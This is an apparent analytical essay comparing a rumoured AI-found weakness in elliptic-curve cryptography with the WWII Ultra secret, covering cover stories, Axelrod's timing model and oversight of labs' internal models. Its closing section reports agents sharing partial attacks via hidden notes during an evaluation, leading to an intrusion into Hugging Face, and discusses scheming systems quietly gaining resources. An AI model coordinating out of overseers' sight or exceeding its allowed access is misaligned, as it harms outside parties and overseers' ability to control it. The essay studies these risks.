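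The accounts also differ on who was involved and how well they coordinated. VandeHei counts Google among those involved, though it did not sign the joint statement. The labs described close consultation over timing, but VandeHei reports that the NSA published its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

The labs did not mention a request to pause, but they cited an article from that week in which Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Citing it could be a polite objection to pausing.

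### How a likely target came out

The table shows how much outsiders knew by 6 December. The government and the labs had confirmed the outline, but most of the rest was inference or hearsay.

| Fact | What outsiders had | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| That the weaknesses exist | Official confirmation | The NSA's warning |
| Who found them | Official confirmation | A press report, then the joint statement |
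| Which algorithms they affect | A well-supported guess | Advice on what to replace, and an unnamed source |
| How large they are | Rumour | Blogs and social media |
| When the labs found them | "In recent months" | The joint statement |
| How the attack works | Nothing | |

The guess is that the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve cryptography, a kind of public-key system. An elliptic curve here is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. A user picks a secret number k, adds a fixed public point to itself k times, and publishes the result. Shortcuts make this quick even when k is huge, but recovering k from the result is extremely slow. With N-bit keys, the best known general method takes about 2^(N/2) steps. The most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, have keys of about 256 bits, so an attacker needs about 2^128 steps.

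Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, picked out these two curves within hours of the warning. The NSA had told organisations to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, and its examples included every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also improved greatly, and the NSA didn't mention any such improvement.

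The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, whose view int08h summarises, raised a good objection to reading the list this way. He pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms a decade earlier, so P-256 would have appeared among the unapproved ones anyway. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also notes that the guidance does not describe any of these algorithms as broken or weakened.

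The NSA's recommendations are harder to dismiss. It accepted P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys as temporary measures and left the lattice standards unchanged. An agency that had just learned of a serious weakness in RSA would be very unlikely to direct people to it. Once those three are ruled out, the 256-bit curves are the main remaining candidates among widely used public-key systems.

Google's response suggests the same thing. On 3 December it announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will not trust certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, if their keys use P-256. Google gave them 102 days and set no such deadline for RSA or P-384. If VandeHei is right that Google was in the private talks, it may have known the target, but it did not say so.

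The same day, Schneier added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken and other things were safe for now. He did not have the details and warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken even when it is only weaker than expected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Prince may simply have been giving the safest advice.

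These clues are less independent than they look. Schneier had already quoted Valsorda's analysis when he heard from his source, who may have read it too.

Two days later, Cook (2026) reported speculation in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that a new algorithm reduces the work of breaking an N-bit key from about 2^(N/2) steps to 2^(N/3). For a 256-bit key, that would cut the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^85, a factor of roughly 7 trillion. Cook estimated that the energy for one attack would cost around $100 million, or anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion depending on the assumptions. Breaking a 384-bit key with the rumoured algorithm would take 2^128 steps, as many as people had expected for a 256-bit key.

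This fits the NSA's acceptance of P-384 neatly, but anyone inventing a rumour after reading Valsorda would also have chosen a number that fitted. If the attack improved, each further bit of lost security would halve its cost, so ten more bits would cut it from $100 million to about $100,000.

Defenders also can't decide what to do from the size of the weakness alone. int08h asks what an attacker needs besides the public key. An attack that required many signatures from one device would threaten some users and not others. If the attacker could build one enormous table and reuse it, breaking the first key would take a great deal of computation, and breaking later ones would take much less.

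So the labs kept the method secret, but the defenders' precautions revealed much about the target. This seems unavoidable, since people can't replace an algorithm unless someone tells them which one.

### Bitcoin and the stock market

Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so the rumours gave them reason to worry. Bitcoin's price had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December, as Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026). Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. On 5 December bitcoin climbed from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

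The falls show that investors were frightened, but they are not further evidence about the target, because traders were reading the same notices and blog posts as everyone else.

Hours after the NSA's warning, four wallets that had not moved coins since bitcoin's first year each sent 50 bitcoins to newer and safer types of address, according to a CoinDesk report quoted by Tsai. Each transfer was worth about $2.2 million at the price two days later. The owners were probably protecting their coins. A thief with the rumoured attack could also have moved them, but spending at least $10 million to steal $2.2 million would make sense only if breaking further keys cost much less.

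### An enemy's cipher and a shared one

Britain's own messages were no less safe after Bletchley broke Enigma. British engineers had based their Typex machine on the commercial Enigma, but they could improve it without telling Germany anything.

P-256 and Curve25519 are public standards. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) lists Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp among the programs that have used Curve25519 by default. A government that wants to exploit a weakness in such a curve has to leave its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. It can't repair the curve quietly, because thousands of companies have to make the change and will want to know why. It can protect its own most secret networks, but banks would still be exposed. The NSA didn't need to worry about P-256 on those networks in recent years, because it no longer approved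 the curve for them.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that reading other people's messages is worth G a month to a government, that it would lose L a month if a rival could read its own country's messages, and that the rival has the same method with probability p. Keeping quiet for another month pays only if

G > p × L

With Enigma, L was zero, so any useful decrypt justified silence. If L is five times G, silence is no longer worthwhile once p passes 20 per cent. The calculation doesn't include the harm done when a warning shows a rival where to look while many users still have the old algorithm.

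The labs' experience suggests that p was not small. At least two labs found weaknesses separately within a few months. It is unclear from their statement whether they found the same one, but either way the discoveries did not depend on one exceptional team.

The government also had less choice than Britain did. Rumours were circulating and several companies knew, so it could not have expected to stay silent for long. It chose to warn, but the public record does not show whether it would have done so without the rumours.

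Users can end this kind of advantage by changing the cipher, as Germany could have, but they can't all change it at once. A browser company can set a deadline of a few months, but the NSA warned that owners may have to replace devices that have the old algorithm built into their hardware. An executive order of June 2026 had given federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

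Messages that someone has already recorded stay vulnerable after the switch, and the NSA said that adversaries were collecting them to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital takes two years to change its systems and its records must stay private for ten. A record it sends on the last day before the change has to resist attack for another ten years. An attack that becomes affordable at any time in the next 12 years would therefore expose records that must still be private. Ultra differed in this respect, since few people at Bletchley would have kept a convoy report for a decade in the hope of reading it.

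If the rumoured cost is right, the advantage is also narrower than the one Ultra gave. One solved Enigma key made a whole network's messages readable for the day. A modern browser makes a fresh key for almost every connection, so without a reusable table an eavesdropper would pay about $100 million to read one visit to one website. A certificate authority's key is a much better target, because it could let an attacker impersonate many websites for as long as browsers trusted it. That would explain why Google dealt with those keys first.

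Reading recorded messages leaves no trace, so exploiting the weaknesses would be as hard to detect as Ultra was. Knowledge of them was much harder to contain. Private companies found them and then told the government, and the outline was public within about half a year. Bletchley, by contrast, belonged to a government that chose which allies to tell. The models that found the weaknesses also remained available for other work, whatever happened to these ciphers.

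### Looking for weaknesses and talking about them

The labs say they test their models' codebreaking ability before release to give defenders time to act. Cryptographers have always gained confidence in a system by trying and failing to break it. Goldwasser's point and the record of parallel discoveries in AI both support this.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, which gives a rough idea of how much time defenders have. If the American labs made their discoveries in August 2026 (an invented date, since they are withholding the real one), a Chinese lab would have models of similar ability around March 2027. Epoch's full range of lags would put that date between December 2026 and October 2027. Schneier thought OpenAI's internal ban would help for only a few months, until downloadable models caught up.

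Although the labs defend open research, they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures could stop criminals, but they will also obstruct outside cryptographers who want to check the same algorithms. Legitimate research would then depend more on the labs' own staff and the people they choose to work with.

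Christopher Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, is more worried about how secrecy affects the people who have to respond. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he complained that NIST had published one short statement, which named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures. He understood that the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet. He feared that companies, with only hints to act on, would rush to replace important systems without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the Y2K bug. A failed upgrade can shut down a hospital or an airport even without an attack.

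Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices. According to Soghoian, Joyce called the move to post-quantum cryptography a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. His view seems right for an ordinary company if an attack costs anything like $100 million. It is less reassuring for a certificate authority, whose keys might be worth that much to a hostile state.

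Soghoian and Joyce don't contradict each other as much as they seem to. If the labs or the government had published the approximate cost of an attack, companies could have seen for themselves whether Joyce was right. An attacker would have learned something from that number, but much less than from the method.

### Whether the NSA already knew

Wang suspects that the AI labs rediscovered something the NSA already knew by 2015. That year the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list, began requiring 192-bit security from elliptic curves while accepting 128-bit security from RSA, and told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. It cited progress in quantum computing. Wang argues that quantum computers would threaten RSA too, so the NSA must have been worried about elliptic curves in particular.

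On this theory, the NSA kept the weakness secret because it was useful for surveillance, and gave up the secret once AI could find the weakness. That would resemble Ultra more closely than anything the labs did, except that the NSA would have been exploiting a cipher that Americans also used.

The evidence is circumstantial. Wang asks how the NSA could have become confident in a few weeks that P-384 was still safe. If the rumour about 2^(N/3) steps is correct, the NSA needed only to divide 384 by three, although that would not rule out a better attack later. Wang also suggests that the NSA resisted hybrid methods because it knew their elliptic-curve half was worthless. Valsorda, however, thought the NSA's change of mind made it more believable that the agency had only wanted to keep things simple.

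Soghoian takes no position on whether the NSA knew, since only people with access to classified information can say. But he argues that if it did, an earlier warning would have let everyone switch at a sensible pace. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions, because the whole economy bears the risk.

### Whether anyone has used the weaknesses

By 6 December neither the labs nor the government had reported that anyone had exploited the findings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance about spying, because a state that decrypted recorded messages would leave nothing for the victims to find.

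Outsiders cannot tell whether another lab or state found the weaknesses first, either. The labs withheld their discovery dates, and a state that meant to use such an attack would have no reason to announce its discovery. This case also cannot show how often AI labs keep valuable discoveries secret, since a well-kept secret would not have appeared in the news.

Bitcoin theft would be easier to notice, because anyone can see coins leave a wallet. Even then, the public record shows only that someone had a valid signature. The owner of an active wallet would soon complain, but there may be nobody left to complain about coins that have not moved since bitcoin's first year.

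## When to use a secret advantage

A thief who could forge bitcoin signatures might quietly take coins from abandoned wallets for years, or empty the richest active ones in a night and expose the method. Allied commanders faced a similar choice whenever a decrypt revealed an enemy ship's location. If they attacked every target, the Germans would eventually change the cipher, but decrypts were of little use unless someone acted on them.

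Britain let commanders act on Ultra only if some other source could explain how they knew. In *Enigma*, the economist Oehlen (2025) quotes the Admiralty's version of the rule, that the "source must never be jeopardized" by an operation likely to make the enemy suspicious.

### How cover stories worked

In the Mediterranean, decrypts often gave the routes and sailing times of Axis supply ships bound for North Africa. Before attacking, the British sent an aircraft or submarine on a patrol that would pass the ships as if by chance. The ships' crews reported seeing it, so Axis commanders already had an explanation when the attack came. The British also sent patrols to other areas, so that their own aircrews wouldn't wonder why a single flight always found something.

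Hinsley said in his 1993 Cambridge talk that the Axis came to believe Britain had about 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta. Britain had 25 submarines and at times only three aircraft.

There wasn't always time for a patrol. Once, when five ships left Naples with supplies the Axis armies badly needed, Churchill approved an attack based on Ultra alone, and all five sank. By some accounts, the British then radioed congratulations to an invented spy in Naples, and the Germans read the message and believed it.

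In the Atlantic, the usual cover was direction-finding. Several stations took bearings on a U-boat's radio signal, and the lines crossed near the boat. But Oehlen notes that such a fix typically covered about 10,000 square miles, while a decrypt could place a U-boat in a square 11 kilometres across. The fix covered more than 200 times as much sea, so it could explain why warships were searching an area but not why they had sailed straight to the right spot. The British also spread a rumour that they had a new radar that could detect U-boats at very long range.

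A cover story could fail because of something the planners didn't know. In March 1943 the Germans noticed British warships where they would have met a convoy for North Africa if it had been on time. The convoy was running late, so no patrol could have spotted it there. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Churchill threatened to withhold Ultra unless commanders used it "only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged".

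The secrecy also misled the Allies' own analysts. During the war, a US Navy research group estimated how efficiently ships and aircraft searched for submarines, but its data did not show which searches had started from a decrypt. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1952) re-examined the question because the navy was still using some of those estimates and they might have been wrong.

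### What caution cost in the Atlantic

Oehlen tried to measure how far the Allies held back. He matched 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages, from December 1942 to the end of the war, with daily records of 676 U-boats. He then compared U-boats whose positions the Allies had just read with others on patrol at the same time.

After the Allies read a U-boat's position, it sank about 80 per cent fewer merchant ships over the next five days than it otherwise would have, probably because convoys steered around it. Its chance of survival fell by only 1.1 percentage points, which means the Allies sank about one extra U-boat for every 90 positions they read.

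According to Oehlen, the Germans knew exactly how many U-boats they had lost but could only guess how many convoys were at sea, so they learned little when a convoy failed to appear. The Allies could therefore reroute ships freely but had to ration their attacks. In support of this, he finds that nearly all the extra U-boat losses were among the more successful commanders. He also finds that the Allies attacked more readily later in the war, when they had less to lose if the Germans changed ciphers, and that American forces acted on decrypts more readily than British ones.

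This evidence is suggestive, but much of it has other explanations. Many decrypts arrived too late, and many attacks failed. The Allies also read messages faster as the war went on, and the Americans had more of the small aircraft carriers that could reach a distant U-boat. The best commanders may have died more often because they took more risks.

Oehlen estimates that decrypts saved 421 merchant ships over the period, and that the Allies could have saved roughly 80 more if they had struck from the start as effectively as they did in 1944 and 1945. Even if caution accounts for all 80, that loss was small compared with the benefit of keeping a source that saved about five times as many.

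### The dispute over the U-boat tankers

The most valuable targets in the Atlantic were the submarines that refuelled other U-boats. One refuelling extended a U-boat's average time at sea from 41 days to 62. U-boat command arranged the meetings by radio. *ULTRA in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994), an edited US Navy history, describes messages that listed which U-boats would refuel and how much fuel each would get, to the cubic metre.

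Once the Allies were reading these messages again in 1943, the Americans wanted to attack the meetings, but the British refused. The tankers waited far from the convoy routes and beyond the range of land-based aircraft, so the Germans would struggle to believe that the Allies had found one by luck. In April, Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, told his American counterpart, Admiral Ernest King, that losing Ultra then would raise shipping losses by 50 to 100 per cent.

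The two navies shared the secret, but Britain had more to lose. It depended on Atlantic convoys for much of its food and nearly all its oil, while the United States could supply itself. If an American attack had led Germany to change the cipher, both navies would have lost the source, however careful the British had been.

The disagreement eased after Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the north Atlantic in late May, because a blackout would now have led to fewer ship losses. The Americans had also begun to use small escort carriers, whose aircraft could reach the meetings and give the Germans an ordinary explanation for an attack. On 12 June, decrypts and direction-finding helped aircraft from one of these carriers, the *Bogue*, sink U-118, a minelayer serving as a tanker. The British then agreed to more attacks.

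Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's U-boat tracking room, had visited the Admiralty's tracking room in 1942 and seen how sparingly it used Ultra, according to HistoryNet. In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, the 1977 talks by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, he defended the American practice. He said the Americans sometimes used Ultra more directly than the British did, but never without a direction-finding fix or a sighting to back it up.

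The Americans included a cover story in their orders. On 2 August the navy told its ships that several U-boats were near a point in mid-Atlantic, without giving a source. The next day it repeated the position and attributed it to direction-finding. The carrier *Card* went to the area, and on 7 August its aircraft found the tanker U-117 refuelling another U-boat and sank the tanker. U-117 was about 43 miles from the latest position the navy had sent, an error that suited the cover story well.

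By the end of October, only one of the ten U-boat tankers in service that spring was left. Weapons and Warfare credits American carrier aircraft, aided by Ultra, with sinking five tankers and reserve tankers between June and August. The naval historian Clay Blair called this kind of story a myth. In a passage reproduced in *WWII Myths* (2012), he cited the Operations Evaluation Group's finding that decrypts helped sink only two of the nine tankers lost that summer. Blair gave more credit to air patrols over the Bay of Biscay and to Dönitz's order that U-boats stay on the surface and fight when aircraft found them.

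Some of the difference may depend on what counts as help. A decrypt that brings a carrier into the right part of the ocean is useful even if a pilot then finds the tanker on a routine patrol. But by Blair's figure, the Americans gained much less from the attacks than popular accounts suggest. The danger was also real, because in August the German navy again suspected that the Allies were reading its messages. The losses in Biscay may have helped protect the secret, because the Germans lost many tankers there for reasons unrelated to a broken cipher.

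### Coventry

According to a well-known story, the British went much further to protect Ultra. On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed much of the centre of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. Winterbotham claimed in *The Ultra Secret* that Churchill had known the target in advance and let the raid go ahead to avoid exposing the source.

Winterbotham's claim that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect Ultra is false. Decrypts showed that a large raid was coming but left several possible targets, including London. The British worked out that the target was Coventry only late on the afternoon of the raid, when they detected the radio beams that guided the bombers, and their countermeasures failed. Churchill was on his way to the country but turned back because he expected the raid to hit London. Ralph Bennett and others who had worked in wartime intelligence rejected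 Winterbotham's account, and Hinsley said in a talk at King's College London (1992) that there was no substance to claims that Ultra had been of value in the Blitz.

The story also makes little sense as an account of how to keep a secret. Churchill had no reason to sacrifice Coventry, because the beams were a separate source of intelligence and gave him a good cover story. If he had sent more guns or fire engines to the city, the Germans would not have needed to suspect Enigma.

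### Axelrod's rule

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) examines when to use a secret advantage. Broken codes, double agents and new weapons can all surprise an enemy, but using them may reveal them. A leader has to decide whether to take that risk now or wait for something more important. Axelrod mentions Coventry in a footnote as a disputed case.

Axelrod's solution is to set a threshold and act only when the stakes reach it. He illustrates this with a dice game in which waiting for a better roll costs money. The best strategy is to stop at a three or higher. On average, this earns $8.25, while accepting the first roll earns $7 and holding out for a six loses $3.

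Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed the idea for secret ways into a rival's computers. Their model uses these quantities:

- *s*, the stakes now, meaning what the holder would gain by using the advantage in this period.
- *P*, persistence, the chance that the advantage still works in the next period if the holder leaves it unused.
- *S*, stealth, the chance that it still works in the next period after the holder has used it.
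- *w*, the discount factor. At 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now.
- *V*, the value of holding the advantage, counting all its likely future uses.

Using the advantage now brings s, plus a chance S of still having it later, so it is worth s + wSV. Waiting is worth wPV. The holder should therefore act when

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is what the holder expects to lose through exposure. To find V, let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, and G the average gain when they do. Then

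V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a roll of a fair die sets the stakes in each period, with w at 0.9, P at 0.95 and S at 0.3. A holder who waits for a roll of at least 4 acts in half the periods, on average, and gains an average of 5 each time. V is then 2.5 / (0.145 + 0.2925), or 5.71, and every other threshold gives a lower V. The table compares this case with two others.

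| Persistence (P) | Stealth (S) | V | w(P − S)V | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 5.71 | 3.34 | Wait for a 4 or more |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 12.94 | 1.75 | Wait for a 2 or more |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.79 | 0.86 | Always use it |

In the second row, a good cover story raises stealth from 0.3 to 0.8. The holder can then act on almost anything, and the advantage is worth more than twice as much. Patience adds much less. In the first row, a holder who acted on every roll would still get 4.79, and waiting for a 4 improves on that by only 19 per cent. On these numbers, Britain gained more from its cover flights than from its restraint.

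Under the rule, Pound and King could also disagree without either being unreasonable. They faced the same persistence and stealth, but Pound valued keeping Ultra more, so he needed higher stakes to justify using it. The U-boats' withdrawal then reduced the value of keeping Ultra (V) and the escort carriers increased stealth (S), both of which lowered his threshold.

Rare but very large stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six faces of the die were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, a holder with the persistence and stealth in the first row should wait for at least 16, the second-best result.

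Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several real cases. In 2010 China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, cut off Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the embargo for something more important, because it was a persistent and conspicuous weapon. They think the attackers were right not to wait before using Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, and it was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev already knew what had happened when they judged persistence and stealth, so both cases are useful illustrations of the model but weaker tests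 of it.

In the model, a rival who is waiting for high stakes does nothing unusual while the stakes are low, so Axelrod and Iliev warn potential targets not to judge their vulnerability by what happens in quiet times.

### When rivals are catching up

In 2014 an unknown software flaw could be a very persistent secret. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, others independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox. Even at 5 per cent, P would be about 0.98 a year.

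AI models have probably lowered that figure a great deal. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months of the Mythos Preview announcement, and governments presumably already held some of them. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching would reduce persistence, though they had in mind a growing market for such flaws. As persistence falls, holders should act sooner and at lower stakes. If P fell to 0.5, the third row of the table would apply, and the holder of a flaw should use it at the first opportunity.

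A warning to defenders can have the same effect. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Anyone who already had a practical attack on those keys would have good reason to use it before then, even on a target they once thought too minor. The period before the deadline may therefore be more dangerous, but the warning was still sensible because it will protect people for much longer than a few months.

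A lead over a follower may also end at a roughly predictable time. The model assumes that P is constant, which suits a flaw that somebody might fix on any day better than it suits a rival who is seven months behind. Suppose instead that an unused lead lasts exactly seven months, that using it leaves a 30 per cent chance of keeping it for another month, and that discounting is negligible. The holder should then use the lead only on a 5 or 6 in the first three months, a 4 or more in the next two, a 3 or more in the sixth, and any roll in the last.

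A lab or state whose lead is slowly shrinking has some reason to be patient at first, but becomes less cautious as its rivals catch up. Even if it looked harmless for the first few months, it could behave quite differently near the end of its lead.

When to use a secret depends partly on how many groups have it. If two labs find the same weakness in a cipher, each has to consider that the other might use it first, which lowers its persistence for both. They could agree to wait, as the British and Americans did for a time, but competitors would find it harder than allies to trust each other to keep the agreement.

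### Research and sales

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the holder gains nothing from an advantage that stays unused. But a lab can use a hidden AI model for its own research without revealing it, so waiting may be worth much more than they assume.

In the die example with P at 0.95 and S at 0.3, the holder might also receive a private gain of r in every period that the secret survives. If r is 1, the best threshold rises from 4 to 5. If r is above about 1.5, the holder should never use the advantage openly, even for a 6. The private gain doesn't have to be large, because a holder who stays quiet can expect to collect it for many periods.

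That calculation assumes exposure would end the private gain, as it would have for Bletchley. A lab can keep using its model for research after rivals find out, so it receives r either way, and r doesn't affect when it should act. Exposure matters only because rivals may catch up sooner or a government may intervene. The case for keeping a research model secret is therefore weaker than the example suggests, though it remains strong for a lab whose main advantage is a method others could copy.

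Sales, by contrast, give a company a reason to use an advantage early. Axelrod and Iliev find that when the stakes are much the same in every period, the holder should use an advantage as soon and for as long as possible. Their example is a criminal who has a way to steal credit card details. A company that can earn steady revenue from a model is in a similar position, while a government may be waiting for a war that never comes. A lab could therefore want to use a model right away while its government wants to hold it back.

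Selling access can also pass on some of the ability, since customers can train their own models on the answers. The model has no term for this either. When an advantage stops working, its owner loses it, but nobody else gains it. If H is the harm a lab expects from what rivals will do with the ability they pick up, it should sell only when

s > w(P − S)V + H

H was close to zero for Ultra, but it could be larger than everything else in the formula for a model that is good at attacking computer networks.

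### Where a cover story could still work

A cover story is most likely to work for a single piece of intelligence. Suppose a state's AI system breaks into a rival's naval network and finds out where a submarine will be. The state can send a patrol aircraft, much as the Allies did in 1943, and the rival will probably blame the aircraft or a spy. The cover works equally well whether a person or a machine obtained the information.

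A single break-in may hardly need a cover story. Criminals and governments already attack networks with AI tools that anyone can get, so a victim who finds an intruder has many ordinary suspects. The attacker could use one of these tools for most of the work and save the secret method for the one step that needs it.

A company could plausibly credit its chemists with one promising drug, or its analysts with one good year of trading. Results in these fields vary so much that outsiders don't know what to expect, just as the Germans didn't know how many convoys they should have sighted. A long run of successes would look suspicious.

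A general jump in output is much harder to hide with a cover story. Suppose a lab suddenly does far better in ten unrelated fields, and there is an 80 per cent chance that outsiders would accept an innocent explanation for each. If they judge each case independently, the chance that they accept all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The German navy had the same kind of evidence in August 1943, when radar could explain an attack on one meeting but could less easily explain attacks on every meeting.

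German experts also started from the belief that Enigma was secure, whereas AI labs assume that each competitor has better models than it sells. If an odd result is ten times as likely when a lab has made a secret breakthrough, seeing it should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

Competitors could test a lab's most obvious cover story, that its public model had done the work, by buying the model and trying the same task. They would become suspicious if it kept failing. The Germans had no similar way to check whether a patrol aircraft had really found a convoy by chance. A company preparing to sell shares would also take a legal risk by misleading investors about how it got its results, a risk that the people who made up the long-range radar story did not face.

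A lab could keep its cover story believable by releasing only results that its public model could conceivably have produced. It would then have to withhold the results that made the hidden model worth having, or use them only where no outsider would see them.

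## Who is told: restricted lists and oversight

A lab that uses its best results only where no outsider will see them still has to decide which staff may know about them and what to tell its government. Bletchley had detailed rules about who could read Ultra, but it never had to decide whether to tell the government, because it was part of the government.

### Commanders, couriers and lists

The BRUSA agreement limited Ultra to people who needed it to do their jobs. Wartime regulations for the Pacific and Asia, which the NSA has since released, set how many officers at each level of command could receive it. Signals containing Ultra carried the word a little way into the text rather than at the start, presumably because a fixed opening word would have helped enemy codebreakers.

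Winterbotham created Special Liaison Units to deliver the intelligence. By the end of the war there were about 40, each with a few officers and cipher clerks whose low ranks helped them avoid attention. An officer took the deciphered signal to the commander, waited while the commander read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Commanders were not allowed to repeat the contents in their own signals. They also had to avoid places where the enemy might capture them, which annoyed generals who liked to be near the front.

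In March 1944 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, arranged for each American field command that received Ultra to have a specialist officer to explain it and advise on using it safely. A US Army study in the NSA's records draws on the reports these officers wrote after Germany's defeat. In all, about 28 people held the job in Europe, and most had been lawyers. They often worked in a guarded tent or trailer, with maps on folding boards that locked together. A liaison unit usually brought messages four times a day, and the officer signed for each one, then destroyed or returned it. Each morning the officer briefed the few people on the restricted list, generally for 15 to 30 minutes.

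Some of these officers had misleading titles, such as "Russian Liaison", because colleagues who were not on the list grew curious. Most found reasonable security fairly easy to achieve and perfect security impossible. Their hardest task was to stop generals from acting on a decrypt without a cover story.

### The cost of being left off

During the Normandy campaign, a captured German fighter pilot told an American air wing that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The wing's intelligence officer, who did not have access to Ultra, knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay immediately. The Ultra specialist at the headquarters above the wing remembered a decrypt that put German fighters at Essay, and knew from other decrypts that trenches and ploughing had made Lessay unusable. The wing called off the raid. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed Essay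 and two other airfields nearby, and the Americans attacked all three the next day.

The mistake did no harm because the recommendation went up to someone on the list. If the wing had been free to choose its own targets, its crews would have risked their lives to bomb an empty field.

The Army study in the NSA's records also describes how an Ultra specialist corrected estimates of the German garrison at Brest, which ordinary sources had put at only half its true size. The corps below an army headquarters did not receive Ultra, so the specialists had to help them indirectly. They struck errors out of other people's intelligence summaries, and one slipped facts from decrypts into reports as if they were speculation.

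Some rules outlived their purpose. Army headquarters had to use one-time pads (sheets of random key that operators use once and destroy) because in North Africa the Germans might have overrun a headquarters and captured a cipher machine. The rule was still in force on the Western Front in 1944, when there was little danger of that and a unit with a machine could handle at least three times as many messages.

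The best-known harm came from restricting a different secret. In 1941 the United States was reading Japan's diplomatic ciphers and showing the results to very few people. In one message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. Washington never passed this on to Admiral Husband Kimmel or General Walter Short, who commanded the forces in Hawaii, and Japan attacked on 7 December. Kimmel argued for the rest of his life that the message would have put him on his guard. That may be hindsight, since the officials in Washington who read it were not expecting an attack on Hawaii either.

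Whoever controls a restricted list can also use it in internal disputes. According to flyingpenguin's *Newly Declassified*, a blog post about an official history of how Ultra reached the field, General Douglas MacArthur's staff cut some armies off from Ultra. The blogger is openly hostile to MacArthur, so this claim calls for some caution.

### When the holder is a company

Churchill, who was responsible for running the war, read a selection of decrypts almost every day, so he knew what Ultra produced and could complain if commanders wasted it. Parliament could remove him, though in July 1942, after the loss of Tobruk, the House of Commons rejected a motion of no confidence by 475 votes to 25. Almost none of those who voted knew about Ultra, but they could see how the war was going and knew to hold Churchill responsible.

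The head of an AI lab can also read everything, but answers to a board and investors. Voters can't remove that person, and they may see no results to judge if the lab never releases its best model.

Stix and colleagues argue that this could go wrong in two ways. The company might unknowingly hand its research to a "scheming" system, one that secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. The system could then gain access to more and more of the company's resources while staff believed it was doing ordinary work. Alternatively, the system might do exactly what the company wanted, and research could speed up so much that the company gained great economic and political power before any government noticed. Democratic institutions might then be unable to restrain the company.

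Writing in 2025, they acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way on how carefully companies supervised such systems. OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face has since made the worry about hidden failures more concrete. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a talk in which two OpenAI researchers traced the intrusion to early May. Agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. The public heard about the incident only in July.

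The argument about political power is still a forecast. It depends on one company pulling far ahead of all the others, and nobody has shown that this is happening.

Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that existing laws leave gaps in their coverage of internal models. California and New York both regulate internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The European Union's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those that exist solely for scientific research. A lab might claim that exemption for a model that helps design its successor. The 2025 federal bill had no means of enforcement until a company released the system.

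The quarterly summaries that California and New York require can soon be out of date, because a lab can continually retrain an internal model and connect it to other systems. A product, by contrast, comes out in versions that a regulator can check one at a time. Labs have to report serious incidents sooner, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law also protects some whistleblowers, but New York's does not.

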